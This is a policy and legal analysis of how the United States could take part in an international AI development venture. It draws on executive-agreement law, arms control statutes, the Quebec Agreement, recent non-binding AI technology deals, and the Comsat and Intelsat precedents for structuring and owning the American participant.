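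A lower court has read the President's power more narrowly where trade is involved. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce an executive agreement meant to keep Canadian seed potatoes from competing with American table potatoes. The court pointed out that Congress regulates foreign commerce and had set a different procedure for restricting farm imports, which the executive branch had ignored. The Supreme Court later affirmed the result on another ground, so the reasoning is not settled law. Still, selling chips and models abroad is also foreign commerce, and Congress has legislated on it in detail, so a president could not safely use an executive agreement to get around those laws.

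A president who exceeded these limits could still leave the United States with an international obligation. Under the Vienna Convention, a government that broke its own law in making an agreement can escape it on that ground only if the breach was obvious and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. The allies might therefore have a promise they could not enforce in an American court or, in practice, anywhere else.

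### Whether a cap on AI training would limit American armaments

Congress has also tried to keep presidents from making arms control agreements on their own. Under a provision dating from 1961, 22 U.S.C. 2573(b), the executive branch may not use any act of Congress to commit the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". The executive branch must either make an Article II treaty or get further legislation from Congress.

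President Nixon followed this rule in 1972, when he sent his Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union to both houses of Congress, which approved it by joint resolution. The agreement froze both countries' numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. When it expired in 1977, the Carter administration and the Soviet government each announced that they would keep to its limits while they negotiated a replacement. The administration treated its announcement as a statement of policy that created no obligation, so it did not ask Congress to approve an extension.

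The provision is also hard to apply to a limit on AI training, such as the 10²⁷-operation threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty. It does not define "armaments", and a general-purpose model that writes software and answers questions is not obviously a weapon, although a version that plans cyberattacks or controls drones comes much closer. The provision concerns the armaments of the United States, whereas a company's commercial model belongs to the company. Finally, the limit's effect must be militarily significant, which is hard to judge for a model that nobody has trained yet.

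The answer probably depends on whether the cap covers the armed forces. If the United States promised that neither companies nor the Defense Department would train above the threshold, it would give up a capability its forces could otherwise have, and the case for applying the provision would be strong. If the cap exempted military models, the case would be much weaker, but it would remain, because limits on commercial developers would also limit the models the armed forces can buy from them.

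A president could argue from the words "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act" that the provision restricts only actions taken under a statute, not those taken under the President's own constitutional powers. The argument fits the text, but it would not help much with a cap on private companies, because the President would almost certainly need a statute to enforce one. Opponents could also object that the President was defying Congress's clear wishes, and presidential power is weakest in that situation under Jackson's test.

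Some senators would object even to a cap that both houses had approved. When the Senate consented to several arms control treaties from the 1990s onward, it declared that it intended to approve militarily significant limits only as treaties. A president who wanted to avoid this argument could announce, as Carter did, that the US government would stay below a threshold as long as its partners did the same.

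### How Britain gained and lost a veto over the atomic bomb

In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, President Roosevelt used his own authority to give Britain a veto over American use of a new technology, the atomic bomb.

British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, and their report helped persuade Washington to build one. By early 1943 the American project was far ahead, and its leaders had largely stopped sharing information with the British. Prime Minister Winston Churchill pressed Roosevelt to resume the exchange. On 19 August the two men signed a short document at a conference in Quebec. They agreed that:

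- neither country would use the bomb against the other;
- neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent;
- neither would give information about it to anyone else without the other's consent;
- Britain would accept whatever share of the postwar industrial and commercial benefits the President considered fair.

A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work from Washington. Scientists working on the same part of the project could exchange information fully. The committee would have to approve separate arrangements for the large production plants, where the United States had invested most. An AI consortium could similarly let partners share research freely but require separate arrangements for the weights and training methods of the best model.

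Roosevelt did not submit the agreement to the Senate or tell Congress about it. As commander in chief in wartime, he had a reasonable claim to decide with an ally how to use a weapon, and so few people knew about the agreement that nobody challenged him. The agreement worked while the war lasted. British scientists joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, and on 4 July 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson gave the committee Britain's consent to use the bomb against Japan. Britain never tried to refuse, so we cannot know whether Truman would have respected a veto.

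Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat. After Roosevelt died the following April, American officials could not find their copy of this second agreement, and the British had to send them one. Someone had filed the American copy with naval papers, apparently misled by the project's British code name, "Tube Alloys".

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, which took no account of either promise. The Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, placed tight controls on atomic information, with penalties that included death for the most serious disclosures. It made no exception for Britain and barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Senator Brien McMahon, the bill's sponsor, later reportedly told Churchill that he would have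 handled the matter differently if he had known about the Quebec Agreement.

Leading senators learned of the British veto in 1947 and were appalled. Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, insisted that it be removed. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and let the United States have more of the available uranium, in return for a limited exchange of technical information. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Full cooperation on weapons began only with a 1958 agreement, which Congress had made possible by changing the law.

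Secrecy only partly explains this failure. American courts and agencies must follow a later statute even if it conflicts with an earlier executive agreement, so Congress could have passed the same Act even if it had known about Roosevelt's promises. An ally that contributed chips or researchers to an AI venture relying on a president's signature would run the same risk, and the next Congress might see the technology as an American asset that a president had given away.

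### What a president must now tell Congress

Roosevelt had no general legal duty to report the agreement. Congress created one in 1972 with the Case-Zablocki Act, after senators had uncovered secret military commitments in Asia and elsewhere. The Act originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every binding agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after it took effect. Classified agreements went to the House and Senate foreign affairs committees under a promise of secrecy.

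The system for publishing executive agreements and reporting them to Congress worked badly. For *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith used a freedom of information lawsuit to obtain the State Department's reports to Congress on thousands of agreements. They found that the government had left many agreements unpublished and had reported some late. The reports were supposed to name the legal authority for each agreement, but some cited laws that did not seem to provide it. Most of these agreements rested on claims of authority from Congress, so it was often unclear whether Congress had authorized an agreement or the President had made it alone.

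A second study by the same three scholars, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), examined nonbinding agreements, which the Act did not cover. It found that many agencies made them, on subjects as important as those of binding agreements, and that nobody in the government kept a full record. Presidents could therefore avoid both seeking Congress's approval and notifying it by leaving binding language out of an agreement.

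Congress changed the Act in December 2022, and the new rules took effect in September 2023. Every month, the Secretary of State must now send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees the texts of new agreements, with a detailed explanation of the legal authority for each. The State Department must also publish most of these agreements within 120 days after they take effect. The same duties apply to a non-binding arrangement if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks for it in writing.

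The new rules do not cover non-binding arrangements made under authorities that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies rely on. If the National Security Agency and its British counterpart agreed informally to develop a model together, the Act would not require the Secretary of State to report the arrangement to Congress, although it would require a report on a binding agreement. The Act does not let Congress block an agreement, but members who know about one can pass a law against it or refuse to fund it.

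### The technology prosperity deals

The Trump administration has so far preferred non-binding arrangements for cooperation on AI. In September 2025, the President and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed the first of the administration's "technology prosperity deals". The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and that of the United Kingdom creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend anything, although the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) called the deal a "landmark" agreement. Either government can leave by giving notice. If they cannot agree on a date, the withdrawal normally takes effect after 180 days.

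In the memorandum, the American and British governments say they intend to set up research programmes between their science agencies, work together on models for fields such as biotechnology, cancer medicine and fusion, and share some publicly funded computing power. They also plan to exchange staff between their government bodies that study advanced models. These plans fall well short of a jointly owned frontier model, but they are the kind of work agencies could begin under existing law.

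The money came from companies. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced a combined £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure. Kirkwood reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026) that companies have since abandoned some of these pledges.

The United States suspended the deal after three months. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in December 2025 that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks first. According to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025), American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods. The memorandum was to take effect only alongside substantive progress on a separate trade deal, so Britain had no legal complaint when the United States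 stopped cooperating on AI over a trade dispute.

In February 2026 officials resumed talks on nuclear power and a fusion summit, according to a Financial Times report relayed by CNA (*US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*). In late October, Kirkwood still described the revival as partial, with the two governments unable to agree on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

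The later deals with Japan and South Korea, which Kratsios signed in October 2025, were also non-binding, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*. The "Legal Character" section of the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) rules out binding obligations under either country's law or international law. The memorandum took effect on signature and, unlike the British deal, was not linked to trade talks. Its AI plans cover shared research, exports, industry standards and the enforcement of existing controls on sensitive technology, but the two governments do not propose to build a model together.

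### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The administration's larger grouping, Pax Silica, covers the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and datacentres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

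The signatories of the Pax Silica declaration encourage partnerships across the technology supply chain, including in "frontier foundation models", and say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* prints in full, sets no deadlines, names no projects and promises no money. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies, and interprets it mainly as a signal to the rest of the world.

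The European Union took more formal steps to join Pax Silica than the United States seems to have taken. On 3 June 2026, EU member states' ambassadors authorized the European Commission to join, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026). National ministers were due to confirm this five days later. Member states wanted assurances first, and Paulic's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reported that the declaration was "not legally binding" and left the EU's power to regulate untouched. The Commission signed on 25 June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). An under secretary of state, Jacob Helberg, could sign for the United States, as he did when the United Arab Emirates joined, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*.

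The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 went a little further. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the text, in which ten of the participants agree on what counts as a sensitive technology or critical infrastructure in the AI supply chain. The five proposed working groups would deal with policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and security and resilience. None would develop a model. The governments did not agree on a name for the technology. They call it "super intelligence" and add in a footnote that some participants take this to mean artificial intelligence.

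| Arrangement | Partners | Legal status | US legal authority cited | Public money committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | United Kingdom | Expressly non-binding | None | None |
| Japan Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | Japan | Expressly non-binding | None | None |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 25 signatories by August 2026, including the United States | No clause on legal status, but worded as shared intentions | None | None |
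| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom | No clause on legal status, but worded as a shared understanding | None | None |

A non-binding text does not need to cite an American statute, so the blanks in the table are not a legal defect. But arrangements of this size could plausibly have a significant impact on foreign policy. If so, the Secretary of State must explain to Congress the legal authority behind each one, and members who dislike Pax Silica could use that explanation to ask what the administration thinks it can do without Congress.

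The membership is also not well suited to joint development. Only five of MacAskill's nine proposed founders signed in San Francisco: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The June list of Pax Silica members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) includes Germany and the Netherlands, but neither signed the November text. The new working groups would therefore start without the Dutch government, which controls exports of ASML's machines.

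## Choosing the American participant

Under any kind of agreement, some American body would have to pay the country's share, cast its votes and sign contracts. Intelsat let each government do this itself or name another body, public or private, to do it. Intelsat called the government the "party" and the body that invested and voted on its behalf the "signatory". Comsat was the American signatory.

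For an AI venture, Congress could choose:

- a federal agency, such as the Department of Energy, which already owns laboratories and supercomputers;
- a government corporation, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity producer;
- a new chartered company with private shareholders, like Comsat;
- an existing AI company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which Congress would name in a statute.

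A government corporation that hires private laboratories looks like the most workable American participant for a venture on the scale MacAskill proposes. Private shareholders financed Comsat in place of Congress, but private investors are unlikely to pay for most of a $1 trillion training run whose results they could not freely sell. If the venture needs public money anyway, a publicly owned corporation can hold the American shares and votes and contract with the laboratories for their skills.

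| | Federal agency | Government corporation | New chartered company | Existing AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs it | The President, through the agency's head | A board that the President usually appoints | A board that shareholders mostly elect | Its present board |
| Main source of money | Appropriations | Appropriations, loans and sales | Investors, loans and sales | Investors, loans and sales |
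| What it has on the first day | Staff, security clearances and some computers | Only what Congress gives it | Only what investors give it | Staff, models and contracts for computing power |
| Main weakness | Federal rules on pay, purchasing and income | A new president may replace the board | Directors must also serve shareholders | It would compete with the venture |

A federal agency, like NASA in the Space Station partnership, could start soonest because it already exists and has some power to work with foreign partners. But most federal salaries are capped at around $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI researchers earn. An agency must also normally pay its income into the Treasury, so it could not spend its share of the venture's sales on the next model unless a law allowed it.

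### The fight over who would own Comsat

*An Exploration of the Communications Satellite Corporation* (Smith, 1968) describes three rival plans that Congress had in 1962 for the American share of a satellite system. Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma wanted a company that only telephone and telegraph carriers could own, with 5,000 shares at $100,000 each. The Kennedy administration preferred wider private ownership. Senators Estes Kefauver and Wayne Morse wanted the government to own the system.

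Kerr's plan suited AT&T, which controlled about 80% of the international business. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), Newton Minow, also favoured the carriers because they had the experience and could recover the high early costs through their general rates. Critics replied that satellites would compete with AT&T's undersea cables and that AT&T bought its equipment from its subsidiary, Western Electric. Aerospace companies such as Hughes and General Electric did not want to be shut out.

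Kefauver mainly argued that taxpayers had already paid for the technology. He cited an official's estimate that public money had financed 90% of the country's capability in space communications. Morse added that a for-profit company would not serve poor countries at a loss. The taxpayer argument is weaker for AI, because private investors paid for most of the work on today's leading models. Morse's objection still applies if allies expect the venture to provide services that lose money.

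Kefauver, Morse and eight other Democrats filibustered the bill, calling it a "giveaway" to AT&T, according to Time's *Silence in the Senate*. On 14 August the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end the debate, three votes more than it needed. It had not cut off a filibuster since 1927, according to the U.S. Senate's *Turning Point*.

Public ownership never came close to winning. The Senate voted 74 to 15 to set aside Morse's amendment to keep the system in government hands, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress*, and his proposal for a government satellite authority lost by a similar margin the next day. The House accepted the Senate's version 372 to 10, by Voteview's count, and Kennedy signed it on 31 August.

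Bernard Fensterwald, who ran the staff of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, later remembered antitrust as the major issue (Seavey 1985, *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald*). That concern helps explain the Act's elaborate ownership rules, many of which make most sense as limits on AT&T.

### A private company with three public directors

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorized a for-profit company that "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government". Section 301 applied the District of Columbia's ordinary business law to the company except where the Act provided otherwise. Congress kept the right to change or repeal the Act at any time, so investors had no guarantee that the company's charter would stay the same.

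The President had the most influence over Comsat at the start. He appointed its founders, called incorporators, with the Senate's consent, and he approved its articles of incorporation. Kennedy chose 13 people, including the president of the Washington Post, a Goldman Sachs partner and a vice president of the United Auto Workers, according to Comsat's history of its first ten years. They served as the board until the shareholders first met on 17 September 1964. The first governments had signed the Intelsat agreement by then, so directors picked by a president were in charge of Comsat throughout the negotiations.

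Under section 303, the permanent board had 15 members:

- the carriers that owned shares elected six, and no carrier could vote for more than three candidates;
- the other shareholders elected six;
- the President appointed three for terms of three years, with the Senate's consent.

Comsat's directors and officers all had to be American citizens. The same rule would be awkward for AI. Demis Hassabis, the British head of Google DeepMind, could not be an officer of the American participant, although it could employ him in another role.

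Section 304 capped the carriers' combined holdings at half of the voting stock. Any other shareholder, or group of affiliated shareholders, could hold at most 10%. Foreigners could own up to 20% of the shares not held by carriers, or 10% of the whole company if the carriers held their full half.

Congress later amended the Act to reduce the carriers' seats on the board as they sold their shares. They lost one seat once their holding fell below 45% of the voting shares, and more as it shrank further. At the end of 1972, when Comsat had sold 10 million shares, the carriers held about 30% and AT&T alone owned 2.9 million. The carriers were entitled to three directors at that level, and AT&T could effectively choose all three.

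An AI company modeled on Comsat might sell up to half its shares to the leading laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers, and the rest to the public. The laboratories could receive shares in exchange for computing time or rights to use their models. This would bring in the industry without picking one firm. But the shareholders would be rivals with good reasons to withhold their best work, and their cooperation could raise antitrust problems. The 1962 Act kept antitrust law in force for Comsat and its owners.

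### How much the government could tell Comsat to do

Three directors out of 15 could not outvote the others, so the government needed other ways to influence the company. Section 201 required the President to supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments and international bodies "as may be appropriate", to keep them consistent with American foreign policy. Section 402 required Comsat to notify the State Department when it began business negotiations abroad, and required the department to advise it on foreign policy. Comsat could also ask the department for help.

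The Act did not require Comsat to follow the department's advice. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee had tried to impose stricter control by making the department conduct or supervise all foreign negotiations and approve the agreements. He lost by 56 votes to 19, as the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Move On Satellite* reported at the time.

If Comsat acted against the Act's stated purposes, section 403 allowed the Attorney General to ask a federal court to stop it. These purposes were broad, including world peace and service to poorer countries, so the government could have found grounds to sue in many disputes. But a lawsuit is a slow way to change a company's vote at an international meeting.

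The FCC had more practical power over the company. It set rules for Comsat's rates and purchasing, approved its satellites' technical characteristics, and had to authorize its borrowing and any share issues after the first. Comsat also relied on NASA, which it paid to launch its satellites. No American regulator has comparable authority over an AI developer, so a law that copied Comsat's board without creating such a regulator would give the government much less influence than it had over Comsat.

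For this reason, if Congress charters a private AI participant, the charter should probably give the government direct power to instruct the company. It could require the company to follow the President's written orders on how to vote in the venture, while leaving ordinary business decisions to its board.

### Keeping Comsat American and sharing Intelsat

An ally could gain very little influence over Comsat by buying shares. The Act required cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. With six seats to fill, a group needs just over a seventh of the votes to be sure of one. Foreign investors who bought the full 20% of non-carrier shares allowed to them and voted together could therefore have elected only one of the 15 directors, and that director would have had to be an American.

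The Act opened the satellite system itself to other countries. It required the President to ensure that foreigners could take part in setting up and using it, and section 305 allowed Comsat to own and run it jointly with foreign governments or businesses. The allies therefore got their shares and votes in Intelsat, one level above the American company.

For an AI venture, this arrangement would let Congress limit the American participant to American directors and mostly American owners, while the allies could still own part of the venture. No country would have to accept another's rules for its own participant. Britain could choose a ministry, for example, and Japan a private company.

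The allies' ownership would matter less if the venture depended on the American participant for its daily work. Comsat both managed Intelsat's satellites and cast the American votes in Intelsat. Congress could separate these roles for AI, so that one body held the American votes and the venture hired another to train the model.

### What makes a government corporation

Unlike the states, the federal government has no general law for setting up companies. Congress charters each government corporation in its own act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations* explains, so their structures vary widely.

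The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 adds some common rules on budgets, audits and debt. The Act, now part of the United States Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, lists the corporations it covers. The wholly owned ones include TVA, the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad. The mixed-ownership ones include the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, and the Federal Home Loan Banks. According to GAO's *Government Corporations*, the Act does not define a government corporation or specify when Congress should create one.

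The Act lets an agency create or acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorizes it. This limits what a president could do without Congress. The Energy Department, for example, could not rely on its general research powers to set up a company to hold the American share of an AI venture.

A wholly owned government corporation sends the President a business-type budget each year, with estimates of its income, spending and borrowing. The budget must allow for emergencies and be flexible enough for the corporation to carry on its work. That would suit a venture whose computing costs could change sharply within a year. Congress can also exempt a corporation from the usual federal pay scales. The Tennessee Valley Authority has paid its chief executive several million dollars a year, and paying similar salaries would make it easier to recruit from private laboratories.

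Government ownership need not be permanent. During the debate over Comsat, the satellite company, a consulting firm called the United Research Corporation suggested that the government own it first and bring in private investors later, according to Smith. Congress did something similar with uranium enrichment. It listed the Uranium Enrichment Corporation as wholly government-owned in 1992, and the government sold it in 1998. The private company filed for bankruptcy in 2014. Allies in an AI venture would surely want a say before the United States sold its share to private investors.

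They would also have to accept that a government corporation can change with the presidency. In 2025, President Trump dismissed directors of TVA and left its board without a quorum for months. If this happened to the American participant, the venture might be unable to make major decisions, because MacAskill's voting rules require American support for them.

### When a chartered company counts as government

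Calling a company private, as Congress did with Comsat, does not settle whether the Constitution applies to the company's actions. The Supreme Court made this clear in two cases about Amtrak, the passenger railway that Congress created in 1970. The law creating Amtrak, like Comsat's charter, said the company was not to be "an agency or establishment" of the government.

Michael Lebron, an artist, wanted to put a political display on an Amtrak billboard. Amtrak refused because of its political content, and he sued under the First Amendment, which stops the government from suppressing speech but does not bind private companies. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Court held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if:

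- the government created it by a special law;
- it serves governmental objectives;
- the government permanently keeps the authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Amtrak met all three conditions. Comsat would have met the first two, but the President appointed only a fifth of its board. Government control must also be permanent. The Court distinguished Amtrak from Conrail, a freight railway, because federal control of Conrail was meant to end once it had repaid enough of its debt to the government.

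When Congress declares by law that a company is not a government agency, that label determines matters Congress controls, such as whether the company must follow the laws on administrative procedure. The label can also remove the company's immunity from lawsuits. But Congress cannot use it to take away people's constitutional rights.

A company that counted as part of the government could face limits on what it may do with its AI model. It could not turn away customers because of their political opinions. It might also need a warrant to search users' conversations for evidence of crime, whereas a private company could rely on its terms of service. Users might claim that a model's refusal to discuss a political subject was government censorship, although courts have not settled how the First Amendment applies to such refusals.

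The second case concerned power over competitors. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and a federal regulator to write performance standards together, including limits on the delays that freight railways caused to Amtrak's trains. The freight railways objected that this gave regulatory power to a private company, and a federal appeals court agreed.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), because Amtrak was not really private. The Transportation Secretary held most of its shares and sat on its nine-member board, and the President appointed seven of the other eight members. Congress set many of its goals and some of its routes. Amtrak had also received more than $41 billion in federal subsidies over 43 years. The Court gave more weight to this "practical reality" than to Congress's statement that Amtrak was not part of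 the government.

The Court looked at these facts together and did not say how many of them are needed for a company to count as part of the government. A chartered AI company with only a few directors appointed by the president might still count if it depended on federal money and Congress dictated its work. It is safer to assume that courts would look closely at any company that spent hundreds of billions of public dollars.

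Although Amtrak was part of the government, the appeals court ruled in 2016, when the case returned to it, that the law was unfair because it let Amtrak regulate its rivals while having commercial interests of its own. In 2018 the court removed a provision for binding arbitration and let the rest of the law stand, because without arbitration the federal regulator could refuse to approve the standards.

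An AI participant would face the same objection if it helped decide which of its competitors could train models above the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. Congress should leave such decisions to a separate regulator. The officials involved would also have to be appointed under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how people who exercise federal power get their posts.

### Naming an existing company

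In 1978 Congress named an existing company, Comsat, as the only American participant in Inmarsat, an international organisation that provided satellite communications for ships. Comsat had to meet the financial obligations itself and was the sole American representative on Inmarsat's managing body.

Congress gave the President firmer control this time. Under the amended Communications Satellite Act, the President could supervise Comsat and issue instructions on its dealings with foreign governments and with Inmarsat. The FCC could give instructions on regulatory matters, but the President's instructions prevailed if the two conflicted. A later amendment protected Comsat from liability for carrying out specific written instructions from the US government.

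An AI company would need similar protection. Suppose the President told Anthropic to vote to delay a model that its investors expected to be very profitable. The company's directors would have to obey the President and also answer to their shareholders, who might sue.

The precedent is a weaker guide to which company to choose. Comsat was already the chosen American company for international satellites, so Congress did not have to favour one rival over others. Several companies are near the frontier of AI, and the lead changes often. A law that named OpenAI could look outdated a year later if Anthropic or Google had a better model. Congress would do better to set out qualifications and let an official choose a company by competition, for a fixed term and with a right to replace it.

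The winner would have the conflict of interest that worried AT&T's critics. It would sell its own models while voting on how quickly the venture released competing ones. Congress could require a separate subsidiary with its own staff and board, but the parent company would still profit if the subsidiary moved slowly.

Foreign ownership would also complicate the choice. SoftBank of Japan is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and shares in a listed company trade every day. Congress would have to exempt the company from a foreign-ownership limit like Comsat's or make some foreign investors sell.

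### Hiring, buying or taking a laboratory

Any plan to bring a laboratory into the venture has to deal separately with its staff, models and computers. The researchers can resign, and Amazon, Google or Microsoft may own the datacentres the laboratory uses.

Contracts are the simplest way to do this. The Energy Department already hires outside organisations to run all but one of its 17 national laboratories. The government owns the sites and much of the equipment, while the contractors employ most of the staff. An AI participant could build its own secure datacentre and hire a company to train a model there. It could contract separately with a cloud provider for extra computing power.

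The hardest terms to negotiate would concern what the company kept. It would probably want to use its existing methods without giving them to the allies, and to use what it learned from the venture in its own products. If the contract only licensed the model to the venture, the company might still own the weights, so the participant would need to settle who owned them before paying for training. It would also need copies of the code and records required to continue with another contractor.

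A contract also requires the company's consent. In July 2025 the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The following February it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to drop some restrictions on military use of its models. That Act lets the President make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work, although its main powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The President probably could not use these powers to make a company build a new kind of model or hand over its weights. The original 1950 Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953.

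Buying a company would give the participant more control at a much higher price. At Anthropic's November valuation of about $1.5 trillion, half the shares would cost about $750 billion, before any premium to persuade the owners to sell. A majority of the shares might not give the buyer control, because some AI companies give other bodies special powers over their boards. For example, OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of its operating company. The buyer would also have to offer the researchers good reasons to stay.

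The government could instead take property by force of law and pay for it. The Fifth Amendment allows this for a public use if the owner receives just compensation, which usually means the market price. A president would need authority from Congress, as the Supreme Court showed when it ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, so a company could almost certainly claim compensation for secret model weights.

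Existing law lets the government use patented inventions without permission, leaving the owner to sue for payment. This power would not help much with model weights, which companies protect mainly by keeping them secret.

The compensation for a taking would be hard to predict. The Army took over a laundry for several years during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as for the use of the building and machines. An AI company whose weights the government shared with eight other countries could similarly argue that it had lost much of its business. The compensation might then approach the cost of buying the company, and the government still could not make the researchers work for it.

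Taking a laboratory would therefore make sense only in an emergency, or if its owners refused every reasonable offer. Contracts can start earlier, are easier to end, and would let the venture use more than one laboratory.

### The legal basis for the federal equity stakes

The federal government acquired its company stakes in 2025 and 2026 using powers scattered across older programmes, mainly to support chips, defence supplies and energy.

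The largest early deal was with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 that Intel had not yet received. The Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees, and lets the Commerce Secretary make other agreements on suitable terms, but it does not expressly mention buying shares. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

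Some other deals used different laws. The Defense Department used the Defense Production Act to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earths. The Energy Department obtained rights to 5% of Lithium Americas and 5% of its Nevada mining project while renegotiating a federal loan. The Commerce Department used the CHIPS programme again in January 2026, when it agreed in principle to take about 10% of USA Rare Earth as part of a $1.6 billion package.

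Some of these laws may not allow share purchases. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York demanded almost 80% of the insurer AIG as a condition of an emergency loan. A federal claims court ruled in 2015 that the lending law did not permit this, although it awarded no damages. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2017 because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim. The same obstacle could keep courts from ruling on the recent stakes, since the companies agreed to them and ordinary taxpayers usually cannot sue.

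When Congress created the International Development Finance Corporation, it expressly allowed the corporation to buy shares as a minority investor. A statute for an AI participant could use similar language. It could also specify whether the participant may hold a majority and what happens to the shares if the venture ends.

Without a new statute, the government would have to rely on existing programmes, which would be a poor fit. The CHIPS Act concerns semiconductors, so it might cover a supplier of AI chips, but it doesn't clearly cover a company that trains models. The Defense Production Act covers technologies essential to national defence, which could include AI, but its fund is tiny compared with the price of a leading laboratory.

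The government has also gained influence over a company without paying for shares. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government received a "golden share", which means the company needs the President's consent for certain steps, such as moving its headquarters or sending jobs abroad. The government could demand the share because the purchase needed clearance under the law on foreign investment. An American AI company that was not selling itself to a foreign buyer would have no such reason to agree.

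## Dividing votes and management between Comsat and its partners

Whichever body Congress picked to take part in an AI venture, its influence would depend on the votes and duties that the allies agreed to give it. In 1964, Comsat got 61% of the votes in Intelsat and the job of managing the satellites for a fee, although the most important decisions also needed votes from other members.

An AI venture could adapt most of these voting rules, but it should be more careful about making the member with the most votes its manager. The other members could stop Comsat but could not direct it, and federal agencies struggled to keep up with what it was doing.

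### Two agreements, signed on the same day

In early 1964 Comsat's chairman, Leo Welch, and its president, Joseph Charyk, toured London, Paris, Bonn and Rome with officials from the State and Defense Departments. They showed the Europeans a draft of the agreement that would create Intelsat, according to *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*. Negotiators finished the work at a conference that opened in Washington on 21 July. *International Satellite Communications and the Law* explains that they produced one agreement between governments and another between communications ministries and private companies.

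Both texts appear in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The main agreement covered Intelsat's purpose, its voting rules and the choice of manager. The Special Agreement covered payments, contracts and the manager's duties. Under Article II of the main agreement, each government had to sign the Special Agreement itself or name a communications body to sign it. France signed for itself, Britain named its Postmaster General, and Japan named the telecommunications company Kokusai Denshin Denwa.

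Article II left each government's relations with its signatory to that country's own law. The other members therefore counted Comsat's votes without asking whether the US government had approved them, and Intelsat had no rule for disagreements between Comsat and the US government.

The separation was less complete for payments. A signatory that was three months late with a payment automatically lost its rights. If it still had not paid after at least three more months, Intelsat's governing committee could treat its government as having withdrawn. The United States could therefore have lost its membership if Comsat had gone bankrupt, even though only Comsat had promised to pay.

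The American delegation called Intelsat a joint venture in a paper included in *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). Intelsat was not yet a legal body that could own property. The signatories owned the satellites in undivided shares, so each had a percentage of the whole system rather than a satellite of its own. Comsat signed the contracts in its own name.

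### The authority of the 1962 Act

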